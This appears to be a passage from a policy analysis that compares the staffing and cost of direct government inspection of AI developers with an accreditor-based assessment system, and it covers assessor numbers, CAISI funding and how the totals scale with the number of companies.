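Direct inspection needs 16 fewer people, because it has one set of managers instead of three and no accreditors to license. A single inspectorate could also respond better to a crisis. An accreditor with 16 assessors can run only two full teams at a time, so a serious incident at one company would take people away from the other company. An inspectorate with 48 assessors could move a team from any of six companies.

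The accreditors' advantage is that they keep 45 jobs off the government payroll, which matters if the government can't fill those jobs because of the pay gap. If the gap is only a matter of money, Congress could afford to close it. At $1 million a year for each person, including computing, 66 government employees would cost $66 million. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, though that would also have to cover CAISI's other work.

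The result depends heavily on the number of companies. With 60 developers on the same timetable, the assessments would need 480 assessors, and a government that inspected them all directly would have to employ about 500 people. If it used accreditors, it would need about 48 people for rechecks and perhaps 20 or 30 for everything else, which is over 400 fewer. Khan accepts that a mixture of government and private assessment would be reasonable if the work grew. It could grow even without new developers, because each company may have more models and internal uses to check.
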